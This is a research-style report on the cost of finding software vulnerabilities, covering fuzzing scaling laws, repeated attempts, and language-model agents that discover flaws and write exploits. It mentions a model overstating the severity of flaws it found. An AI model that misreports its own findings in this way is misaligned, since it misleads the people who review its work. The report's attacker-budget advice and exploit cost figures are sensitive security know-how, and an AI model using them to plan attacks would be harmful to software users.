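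Security tasks often come with a much better check, such as a captured flag or a crash. Wei and colleagues note that attackers can usually tell an attack has worked because it gives them access or hidden information, and that the profit from attacks can justify many failed attempts. When the check is reliable and easy to run, every increase in pass@k increases real success, and the attacker can stop paying for attempts as soon as one works.

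Automatic checks can be wrong, though, and more attempts give them more chances to accept a failure. A check that wrongly accepts 1% of failures will accept at least one of 100 failed attempts about 63% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Checking for a flag rarely accepts a failed attempt, because an agent is very unlikely to guess the flag. A crash is weaker evidence of success, since it may be harmless.

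When people have to check the reports, their time can easily cost more than the computing power. As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs 1 dollar, has a 1% chance of finding a real flaw, and always produces a plausible report. With a free automatic check, the average cost per real flaw is 100 dollars. If an expert paid 100 dollars an hour must spend half an hour on each report, the average rises to 5,100 dollars, and halving the price of tokens would save only 50 dollars. Whenever review costs much more than the attempt itself, cheaper computing power does little to lower the total cost.

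People also can't check answers at this volume. Brown and colleagues had 1.28 million attempted solutions from the same Llama model to a set of school mathematics problems, and they graded by hand the reasoning in 105 of those with correct answers. The reasoning was valid in 96, which suggests that a good enough automatic judge could use the reasoning to help identify correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues report a small pilot in which a language model choosing among several answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. The poor results from 2024 may therefore be due more to the judges available then than to any lasting limit.

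### Targets that remember, and attempts that learn

The pass@k formula requires a fresh start for every attempt. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those that keep a record of what has happened. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt against a target like the login page, so the relevant measure is pass@1.

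This is a little too strict, because many real systems tolerate some failures, and a criminal can move on to another victim. But the next victim may be easier or harder to attack, so the chance of success may differ from *p*. Repetition is most valuable in the parts of an attack that run on the attacker's own machines, such as searching a copy of some software for flaws. For instance, a language model searched the operating system OpenBSD in about a thousand runs.

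Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker. In a search, later attempts use what earlier ones found, whereas in plain repetition the tenth attempt makes the same kinds of mistakes as the first. The chance of success in a search can therefore rise from one attempt to the next, and a task that was out of reach at first may become solvable. Neither the pass@k formula nor the forecasting method of Kazdan and colleagues covers this case.

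Wei and colleagues tested several published methods of this kind, alongside plain repetition and longer runs, on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved more puzzles when it made use of earlier failures than when it made the same number of independent attempts. It solved 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt. The best method raised this to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, with eight hours on one high-end graphics chip, costing less than 36 dollars.

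Part of that gain comes from having more than one attempt. If all 36 puzzles had been equally hard, a second independent attempt would have raised success from 58% to 82%. Comparing search with plain repetition is therefore more informative than the headline figure, but the comparison covers only one model and a small set of easy puzzles. It still suggests that a safety test based on independent attempts gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the same number of attempts.

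### One long run or ten short ones

Repeated attempts use tokens that could have gone into a longer run. McFadyen and colleagues compared these two options on five benchmarks, none of them about security. They either gave one run the whole budget, which was 5 million to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark, or divided it equally among ten runs. They averaged the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Keeps its state during a run? | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
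|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | No | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | No | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Yes | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Yes | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | Yes | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs helped least on the three benchmarks where the environment keeps its state, meaning that files the agent has written and programs it has installed are still there at the next step. Wei and colleagues use "state" in a different sense. Here, every run began with a clean copy of the environment, and no target became more suspicious after a failure. Starting again set the agent back because it lost the work it had already done. On a real network, an attacker might both lose its work and face a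 more suspicious target.

Some of the gains are less certain than they look. The FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so its gain of 2.8 points amounts to about two more solutions out of a possible 72 across the six models. The HealthBench gain is probably exaggerated. The answers were graded by a language model whose scores often differed noticeably from those of stronger models, and the best of ten answers is more likely to be one that it scored too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because its grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

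Splitting the budget also tended to help newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on TerminalBench too. A model that can recover from its own mistakes gains less from starting over. The trend is tentative because there were only six models per benchmark, but it fits the finding that newer models keep benefiting from longer runs on security tasks.

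TerminalBench is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to hacking. If security tasks behave like it, an attacker with a few million tokens would do better to use them all in one run, and should split them across several attempts only with a larger budget.

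## What did fuzzing show about the cost of each further bug?

Security testers ran into diminishing returns from computing power long before language models. Fuzzing feeds a program automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. It needs little human attention once set up, so a company can do more of it by adding machines. Böhme and Falk report in *Fuzzing* (2020) that Google was by then fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects.

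The simplest fuzzers generate inputs blindly. Most modern ones use coverage feedback. They record which parts of the code each input runs, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter those to make further inputs. In a talk at It Will Never Work in Theory, a software research event, Marcel Böhme gave the example of a program that crashes on only one particular four-character input. Blind guessing takes about 4 billion inputs on average to find it. A fuzzer with coverage feedback needs only about 10,000, because it keeps any input that gets the first character right and builds on it. Finding this bug as quickly without feedback would take about 400,000 times as many machines.

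### Two laws

Böhme and Falk wanted to know how many more bugs a tester finds by adding machines. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs with LibFuzzer and AFL, two popular fuzzers that use coverage feedback, using more than four years of processor time in total. Most of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Another 25 came from a standard test suite whose programs each have at least one known vulnerability.

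They estimated how large fleets of machines would perform by recording when one machine made each discovery and dividing those times by the number of machines in the fleet. A bug found after 64 minutes counted as one that 64 machines would find in one minute. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In a small trial with up to 32 fuzzers running at once, those that didn't share their inputs did little better than blind fuzzers, so real fleets may do worse than the laws predict.

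The first law is that, in a fixed time, multiplying the number of machines by a given factor adds at most a constant number of new bugs. If doubling the machines finds one more bug, finding the next one takes another doubling. The second law is that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes only twice the machines. Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to crash the same 166 test runs from almost six hours to less than a minute.

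The second law is an assumption of the method, since dividing every discovery time by 512 must make every discovery 512 times faster. The first law is a finding, but strictly it is about time. A fuzzer finds roughly the same number of additional bugs each time its running time doubles.

Böhme and Falk tested the first law by fitting a straight line to discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, the line accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the number of crashed runs and more than 99% of the variation in code coverage. For vulnerabilities in the test suite, it accounted for 98.6% in one-minute runs and 97.3% in eight-minute runs. With AFL, discoveries often grew more slowly than a straight line would predict. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than 8 machines did.

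These fits are less conclusive than they look. The OSS-Fuzz plots cover only three doublings, from one machine to eight, and a straight line fits many curves well over that short a range. For example, if discoveries grew as the number of machines to the power 0.3, each doubling would add 23% more discoveries than the previous doubling did, but a straight line would account for about 99% of the variation. The vulnerability data are a better test because they cover up to eight doublings, but they come from only 25 programs.

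For one program, libxml2 (a library for reading structured text files), the pattern changed partway through, when AFL's coverage suddenly began to rise faster. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two straight sections with different slopes, so extrapolating from the first section would have given wrong predictions for the second.

### Common bugs and rare ones

A simple probability model explains the first law. Suppose that each random input has a fixed chance *p*ᵢ of triggering bug *i*. The pass@k formula then gives the chance of finding each bug within *n* inputs, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of different bugs found:

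B(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

For a rare bug, the term is close to n · pᵢ at first, so doubling the number of inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding that bug. Once the fuzzer has probably found it, further inputs barely raise that chance.

The table compares two imaginary programs with five bugs each. In the first, the bugs have chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, and so on down to 1 in 10 million. In the second, every bug has a chance of 1 in 100,000.

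| Inputs tried | Bugs found when rarity varies | Bugs found when all are equally rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1.74 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 2.74 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.63 | 5.00 |

In the first program, each further bug takes about ten times as many inputs to find, because it is ten times rarer than the last. If each were only twice as rare, it would take twice as many. The second program doesn't follow the law. Its fuzzer finds almost no bugs at first, then nearly all of them within two tenfold increases in inputs.

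The law therefore depends on how a program's bugs are spread between common and rare. Böhme and Falk simulated programs whose bugs were spread evenly over 32 successive halvings of probability. The curve was S-shaped with one bug and nearly straight with a thousand. They present this as a possible explanation, not a proof. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly attributed the slow rise of benchmark scores under repeated attempts to a few problems with a tiny chance of success.

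Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* derives the same sum independently but gets a different curve from it. It found that a single group of equally rare bugs fitted real fuzzing data reasonably well, and that three groups fitted almost perfectly. A three-group curve eventually goes flat, whereas a straight line on a logarithmic scale keeps rising. Both can fit the same early data, but they give very different forecasts of how many bugs a hundred times more computing power would find.

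### An attacker with twice the defender's machines

Böhme and Falk illustrate the first law with a hypothetical example. Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and no longer finds anything. It switches to 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, finds five critical bugs in a month, and fixes them. According to the paper, an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on the repaired software for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug with 5 million machines, and finds at most five with 250 million.

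The second figure follows from the law, since another hundredfold increase should bring another five bugs. The paper doesn't derive the 15%, but it matches log 2 / log 100, which is about 0.15. Doubling the machines goes 15% of the way to a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the attacker should expect 15% of five bugs, or about 0.75 of a bug.

If the fuzzer finds each bug independently of the others, an expected 0.75 bugs means a 53% to 75% chance of finding at least one, not the paper's 15%. The paper's figure would be right if the hundredfold increase had turned up one critical bug instead of five.

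The attacker's prospects are better still under the probability model, because random inputs mostly don't repeat the defender's. After the attack, the software has been tested on three times as many inputs as the defender tried, not twice as many. The expected number of new bugs is then 5 × log 3 / log 100, or about 1.2, and the chance of at least one is 70% or more. Even an attacker who matched the defender's 2.5 million machines could expect 0.75 new bugs. The model describes blind fuzzing, though, and these figures might be lower for a fuzzer with coverage feedback, which would first have to rebuild the defender's collection of useful inputs.

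The defender's real protection in this example is the price of computing. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting a processor core at about 5 cents an hour. If each machine is one core, a month of computing costs the defender about $94 million and the attacker about $187 million. Few criminals could pay that, but some states could.

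How long attackers and defenders keep fuzzing depends on what a bug is worth to them. A second part of Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that, on purely financial grounds, a company should continue until finding and handling the next bug costs more than the expected cost of leaving it, which is the chance that outsiders discover a vulnerability multiplied by the cost of dealing with it if they do. An attacker should continue until the next bug costs more to find than it would bring in. Attackers with political or military aims and plenty of money will therefore keep searching after a company would stop.

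Attackers who don't mind which program they break into can spread their fuzzing over many programs instead of concentrating on one. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) calls the first approach wide fuzzing and the second deep fuzzing, and argues that wide fuzzing generally costs much less per bug. In the first imaginary program above, 10 million inputs find 4.63 bugs on average. The same inputs divided among 1,000 such programs would find about 1,740. This comparison leaves out the work of setting up a fuzzer for each program, and many of the easy bugs in popular software are already gone. Still, the high cost of the next bug mainly protects programs that someone has already fuzzed heavily.

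### When a fuzzer stops finding bugs

A defender whose fuzzer has stopped finding bugs would still like to know the chance that the next input will reveal one, which researchers call the residual risk. Calculating it exactly would require already knowing where the bugs are. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme proposed estimating an upper limit with statistics that ecologists use for undiscovered species. The "species" are parts of a program, or paths through it, that an input can reach. If inputs still often reach species that no earlier input had reached, many more probably remain undiscovered.

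In one example, after 100 hours of fuzzing, the chance that the next input would follow a new path through the program was about 2 in 100 million. At a thousand inputs a second, the fuzzer would still find nearly two new paths a day, though a new path doesn't necessarily contain a vulnerability.

The usual estimate of the chance that the next input will reach new code is the number of code elements reached exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that this estimate can be badly wrong when a single input opens up a large unexplored region. In one example, the hundredth input raises it from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one element no other input reached. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth, and a tester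 who stopped at a chosen level of risk would have wasted only about a seventh as much time.

In contrast, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that existing methods substantially underestimated the residual risk for fuzzers with coverage feedback. These fuzzers change how they generate inputs as they run, so their past discoveries are a poor sample of what they will find next.

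A fuzzing curve can also flatten while many very rare bugs remain. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being triggered by any given input, and another 100 that each have a 1 in a billion chance. After a million inputs, the fuzzer has found essentially all of the first group and, on average, 0.1 bugs from the second. The curve appears to have leveled off at 100, but half of the bugs are still there. According to Microsoft's analysis, this fundamentally limits how far anyone can extrapolate a fuzzing curve.

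*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. It relies partly on a theorem that no general method can decide every interesting question about what programs do. The theorem rules out a universal test for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular program has many. It is easier to accept Spring's more modest point that if 300 hours of fuzzing find nothing, it is unclear what to conclude about how many vulnerabilities are left.

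### A new tool starts a new curve

These curves and estimates describe one fuzzer running on one program. The chance *p*ᵢ depends on both, so a bug that is rare for one fuzzer can be common for another. Microsoft's analysis describes teams that ran a sophisticated fuzzer for many millions of inputs, after which someone found many new bugs with five lines of code. It suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the security researchers who responded to Böhme and Falk's results, similarly said that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the fuzzing needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

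Fleischer and colleagues compared the two approaches on 54 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. They ran Jazzer, a standard Java fuzzer, on budgets of $98 and $3,264.

| Jazzer's budget | Flaws whose code it reached | Flaws it triggered | Cost per flaw triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 | 26 | 8 | $12 |
| $3,264 | 29 | 8 | $408 |

Spending 33 times as much on Jazzer triggered no additional flaws. A system that added language-model agents to Jazzer triggered between 26 and 41 flaws, and even its most expensive version cost slightly less than the large Jazzer run. The comparison probably overstates the new system's advantage, because its developers assembled the test set and many of the flaws need complex, structured inputs that ordinary fuzzers rarely produce. Still, the Jazzer runs alone show that adding computing power without changing the method was almost useless for triggering more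 of these flaws.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer has no chance of finding bugs in code it can't reach, however many machines run it. Testers can extend its reach by giving it a new entry point into the program. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a widely used program for playing audio and video, which OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed for seven years through only two entry points that covered about 19% of its code. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it.

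When developers add new code, fuzzers also have to search again. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzers found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The rate dropped below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around 2% for more than two thousand sessions.

If the code had never changed and the first law had held, a rate of 20% in the second session would have fallen to about 1% by the 26th and 0.03% by the thousandth. But developers keep adding code, and an earlier study cited by Shirai and colleagues traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. The steady 2% is therefore not evidence against the law, which assumes the program doesn't change.

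This also means the amount of fuzzing needed per bug depends heavily on where testers direct their effort. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several rules for allocating additional OSS-Fuzz sessions. The rules needed about 92 to 180 sessions per vulnerability found. These are averages, so they don't show how many sessions it would take to find the next vulnerability in a program that testers have already searched thoroughly.

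*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modeled how different search methods would perform over ten years. In the model, simple blind fuzzers stopped finding vulnerabilities within months, while the other methods kept finding them throughout. The paper concludes that adding computing power is worth the expense only as long as the search method is "creative" enough to keep finding new flaws at a sufficient rate.

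For language-model agents, a new model is a new tool in this sense. It may easily find flaws that an older model would need an enormous budget to find, or would never find. A defender who searches a program with one model until it stops finding flaws learns roughly what another search with that model would cost an attacker, but very little about what the next model will find.

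## What does a bug cost when a language model looks for it?

Language-model agents have found flaws, often at a cost of a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, in programs that fuzzers and human reviewers had searched for many years. The best-known cost figures come from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

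### What Anthropic paid

In each run, Anthropic gave an agent a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a short request to find a vulnerability. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with "several dozen more findings". Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and others.

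The main OpenBSD flaw cost nearly $20,000 to find, if it is the only finding that matters. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so a buyer who wanted that flaw would have had to pay for the failed runs too.

The average cost is much lower if every finding counts. If "several dozen" means 24 to 60, each finding cost at most about $330 to $830. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use 24 to 48 findings and get $417 to $833. They stress that this excludes the cost of checking the reported findings.

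Even the $20,000 is a poor guide to what finding another flaw as serious as the main one would cost. Finding one such flaw in 1,000 runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 per run, that is between $3,600 and about $800,000 per flaw. The calculation also treats the runs as interchangeable, although each covered a different file.

These runs were short. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the model's price as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so $20 buys at most 800,000 tokens at the full rate. Discounts for rereading text could raise that number, but probably not to the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed for a single puzzle. Anthropic searched widely, and we can infer little from its prices about what one very long run would find.

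### An agent's run and a fuzzer's input

Fuzzing makes far more attempts than an agent does, and each one costs far less. The table uses the earlier figures of 5 cents an hour for a processor core and a thousand inputs a second, though large programs often run more slowly.

| | Fuzzing | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of effort | One generated input | One run of reading code and testing guesses |
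| What $20 buys | About 1.4 billion inputs | About one run at OpenBSD prices |
| What it finds | Mostly crashes and memory errors | Memory errors, and also logic flaws, where a program breaks its own security rules without crashing |
| What it misses | Code it can't reach, flaws that need very unusual inputs, and most logic flaws | Flaws in code it never reads, or reads and misjudges |
| Who confirms the result | An automatic crash detector | A crash detector for memory errors, usually a person for logic flaws |

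The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg shows how differently the two methods search. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. That is a small amount of testing, since a single core running a thousand inputs a second would get through five million in under an hour and a half, for about 7 cents. It is more impressive that the flaw went undetected for 16 years, because FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world.

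Triggering this flaw took an extremely unusual video file, so a fuzzer could run the faulty line without exposing the mistake. Once a coverage-guided fuzzer has reached the line, it gets no signal that it is getting closer to triggering the flaw. An agent can read the line, notice the mistake and work out what input would expose it. On each attempt, the model had a much better chance of finding the flaw than a fuzzer, whose chance was tiny.

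This doesn't establish that the model finds more flaws per dollar than fuzzing does. The $10,000 spent on FFmpeg would have bought 200,000 core-hours of fuzzing, and Anthropic didn't test how many flaws that would find. Carlini and colleagues also thought this flaw would be hard to exploit, so it wasn't very valuable to an attacker.

A broader test suggests that years of fuzzing had missed many bugs. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets, while the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did so on none. Anthropic didn't publish the cost of this test.

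Agents have a clearer advantage on logic flaws, which fuzzers can hardly detect, but spending more doesn't reliably help agents find them. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on flaws in business software's rules about who may do what. Its main test allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In a follow-up with larger budgets on ten tasks, eight of the 139 attempts that the models' safeguards didn't block succeeded. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so only three needed the extra budget. Seven tasks remained unsolved.

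### Does the next bug cost more than the last?

With fuzzing, each additional bug tends to take a fixed multiple of the effort already used. We can't tell from an average such as $830 per finding whether the same is true of agents. We would need a curve of bugs found against money spent on a single program, and none seems to be public.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to one. Seven models searched 12 components of the core of Windows, without source code or hints. Each model ran one long campaign per component and could write up to 3 million tokens in each. The published curves combine the results for all 12 components, but the total would still follow the fuzzing law if each component did.

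Under the logarithmic law, the third million tokens should yield 58% as many new flaws as the second million, because going from 2 million to 3 million is 0.58 of a doubling.

| Model | New flaws in first million | In second million | In third million | Third million predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

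Grok and DeepSeek found fewer flaws than the law predicts, but the shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. If Grok's spending was spread evenly, its first 18 flaws cost about $76 each and its last cost about $1,400. Sol found more than three times as many flaws in the third million as the law predicts. Its cost per flaw rose much less than Grok's, from about $29 in the first million to about $43 after that.

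Sol's late burst could be partly luck, because it had only one campaign per component. Also, 99 of the 116 flaws it found were in three components that read the contents of disks, and an agent that has found one mistake there may quickly find others like it. In a separate experiment, limited to 2 million tokens, the slowdown depended on the tools. With the standard program for making compiled code readable, Sol averaged 46 flaws in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. With one alternative it didn't slow down, finding 41 and then 46.

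Separate runs of one model on an unchanging program should probably follow something like the fuzzing law. Each run starts without knowing what earlier runs found, so the flaws that are easiest for that model to find turn up first and then keep turning up. Anthropic gave each agent a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. It also searched the most promising files first, so later runs should on average find less.

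Later reports can be worse as well as rarer. In the Windows study, all of Grok's reports from the first million tokens described new, valid flaws. That share fell to 50% in the second million and 8% in the third, so a reviewer would have had to read about 12 reports from the third million to find one new, valid flaw.

The law fits a long campaign less well, because an agent that remembers its work can get better at searching a program as it goes. It can recognise a mistake that a programmer keeps making and look for it elsewhere. The law is therefore a reasonable first guess for many short runs, but a poor basis for forecasting what a strong model will find in a long one.

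The choice of target probably matters more than either. Sol's campaigns cost about $360 per component on average. If each campaign cost about that much, a flaw cost around $11 to find in the three disk-reading components and around $190 in the other nine. On four components, Sol spent its whole budget and found a single flaw.

### What other searches have cost

The largest published search covered only the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run that validated 948 flaws, each of which could let an ordinary user of a machine gain greater privileges, and wrote patches for them. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure for the cost, $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw.

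OpenAI's average is higher than Anthropic's for OpenBSD, but it includes automated validation and a proposed patch, and it counts only one serious kind of flaw. It is still an average over a single run, so the 948th flaw may have cost far more than the first.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows how much a cost figure depends on the unit being counted. In the 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched for flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared it with bug bounties, where companies pay a reward for each reported flaw that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

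The $152 was the average cost of a success, not of a new bug. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the security company that finished second, shows that a success could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a report or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. The systems spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,400 successes. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* lists only 54 different planted flaws and 18 real ones. The spending comes to about $5,000 per distinct flaw, though it also paid for patches and for seven teams doing the same work.

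Language models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, less than a quarter. The rest went on ordinary computing, since the competing systems combined models with fuzzing and other automated analysis. Cheaper tokens would have reduced these systems' total bill only slightly.

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million in prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026. If DARPA paid out the full amount, it spent almost $17,000 per flaw. The prize money is a reward rather than a production cost, but it covers the slow work of agreeing on a fix with the software's maintainers.

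Academic tools can also be expensive. *RepoAudit*, one of the tools tested in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), cost an average of $172.77 to scan one project, whatever it found. By contrast, De Wachter and colleagues searched more than 4,000 open-source projects using three desktop computers. They used simple rules to pick out suspicious functions and a small open-weight model to rank them by priority. The team confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws.

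At the October 2026 list price of $6,950 per computer, the hardware comes to about $110 per flaw, even if the team used it for nothing else. However, stronger AI agents and human reviewers confirmed the flaws, and the paper doesn't measure the cost of that checking, which may be much of the total expense.

### Checking the findings

How much checking a finding needs depends on what the searcher wants to know. A crash detector can confirm with almost no work that a memory error is real. It takes more work to decide whether the error is a security problem, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it.

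Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues. But Pesoli and colleagues note that only 22 counted as vulnerabilities. They estimate that an expert would need between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The hours and wages are assumed, but they show that checking can easily cost as much as the search.

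The OpenBSD findings cost at most $330 to $830 each before checking. Adding the same checking costs as before brings that to about $380 to $1,330. If nine in ten findings proved to be vulnerabilities, each vulnerability would cost about $420 to $1,470. If only one in five did, as with Firefox, each would cost about $2,000 to $6,800.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate bugs from 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found 90.8% valid. The reviewed candidates probably weren't a random sample, so a smaller share of the rest may be valid.

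At Pesoli and colleagues' rates, reviewing the other 21,119 would cost roughly $1 million to $10.6 million and take one person 5 to 20 years of work. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to do this work.

Judging severity has been less reliable than judging validity. In Anthropic's first review, expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Agreement was lower for 27 flaws that later received public identifiers, according to Help Net Security. Independent scorers and the software's maintainers disagreed with the model on 14 of them, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those. They kept only one of its eight "critical" ratings. The maintainers often knew that an attacker would need to have special access already, which is hard to tell from source code.

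The cost per bug can vary thirtyfold depending on which bugs are counted. The table shows the cost per bug under several counting standards for Sol's $4,318 search of Windows. Kim and colleagues tested whether each bug still caused a crash in a version of Windows released nine months after the one the models had searched.

| Which of Sol's findings count | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Every distinct flaw that crashes the system | 116 | $37 |
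| Only flaws that still worked nine months later | 46 | $94 |
| Only flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain privileges | 24 | $180 |
| Only flaws that meet both conditions | 4 | $1,080 |

These prices leave out checking, which was mostly automatic. The researchers replayed every reported crash on fresh machines, and a language model then judged whether the explanation fitted the evidence and whether the flaw was new. Human reviewers overturned only one of the 277 reports the model accepted in the main experiment. Models may soon do most of the checking as well as the searching when a crash provides firm evidence, but Anthropic says it has no such near-perfect test for logic flaws.

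Defenders have more checking to do than attackers. A software maker that receives 100 bug reports has to examine all of them, because any one could be serious. An attacker needs only one usable bug and doesn't have to write a patch or persuade a maintainer, but still has to turn the bug into an exploit.

### From a flaw to an exploit

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually needs to take control of the software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, and the model chose 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues give prices for two exploits that each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

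Anthropic chose these two exploits as good demonstrations, so their prices leave out the failures. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, counting them would at most double the price per exploit. Both exploits also relied on a permission that is disabled on most well-secured machines. They started from flaws that other people had already found and fixed, so they would work only on machines without the updates.

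Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. At the price per scan of the OpenBSD search, 3,000 scans would cost about $60,000.

The most widely quoted exploit result comes from an Anthropic test on Firefox. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, for 250 trials per model. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 trials (72%) and got part of the way in another 29. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

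The 72% is the success rate for one stage of an attack under favourable conditions. The testers had removed the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised web page, along with other protections, and every trial began with a crash that somebody had already found. An attacker would still have to find a flaw and then escape the sandbox. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and Help Net Security notes that nobody has independently repeated it.

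Opus 4.6's attempts cost about $4,000 in total, or $2,000 for each of its two crude exploits. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the Mythos Preview trials. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as Opus 4.6's, so if it used about the same number per attempt, each working exploit cost very roughly $70 to $110, about a twentieth of what each Opus 4.6 exploit cost.

Tests by outside researchers had more mixed results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the equivalent part of Google's Chrome. The model also had to get past a protective layer inside that component, and it succeeded at least once on 21 of the flaws. Success meant roughly control of one browser tab, not the whole computer. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in many programs, with a limit of two hours for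 each. The model exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17%, even though the testers had turned off several defences.

Complete attacks on well-defended devices have sold for far more than any of these exploits cost to make. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list in which a broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for one into Chrome. Buyers pay these prices for an attack that works reliably, gets past every layer of defence and stays secret. A $2,000 exploit for a flaw with a published fix lacks that secrecy, but it may be all a criminal needs against a company that is slow to update its machines.

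## How much can a bigger budget make up for a weaker model?

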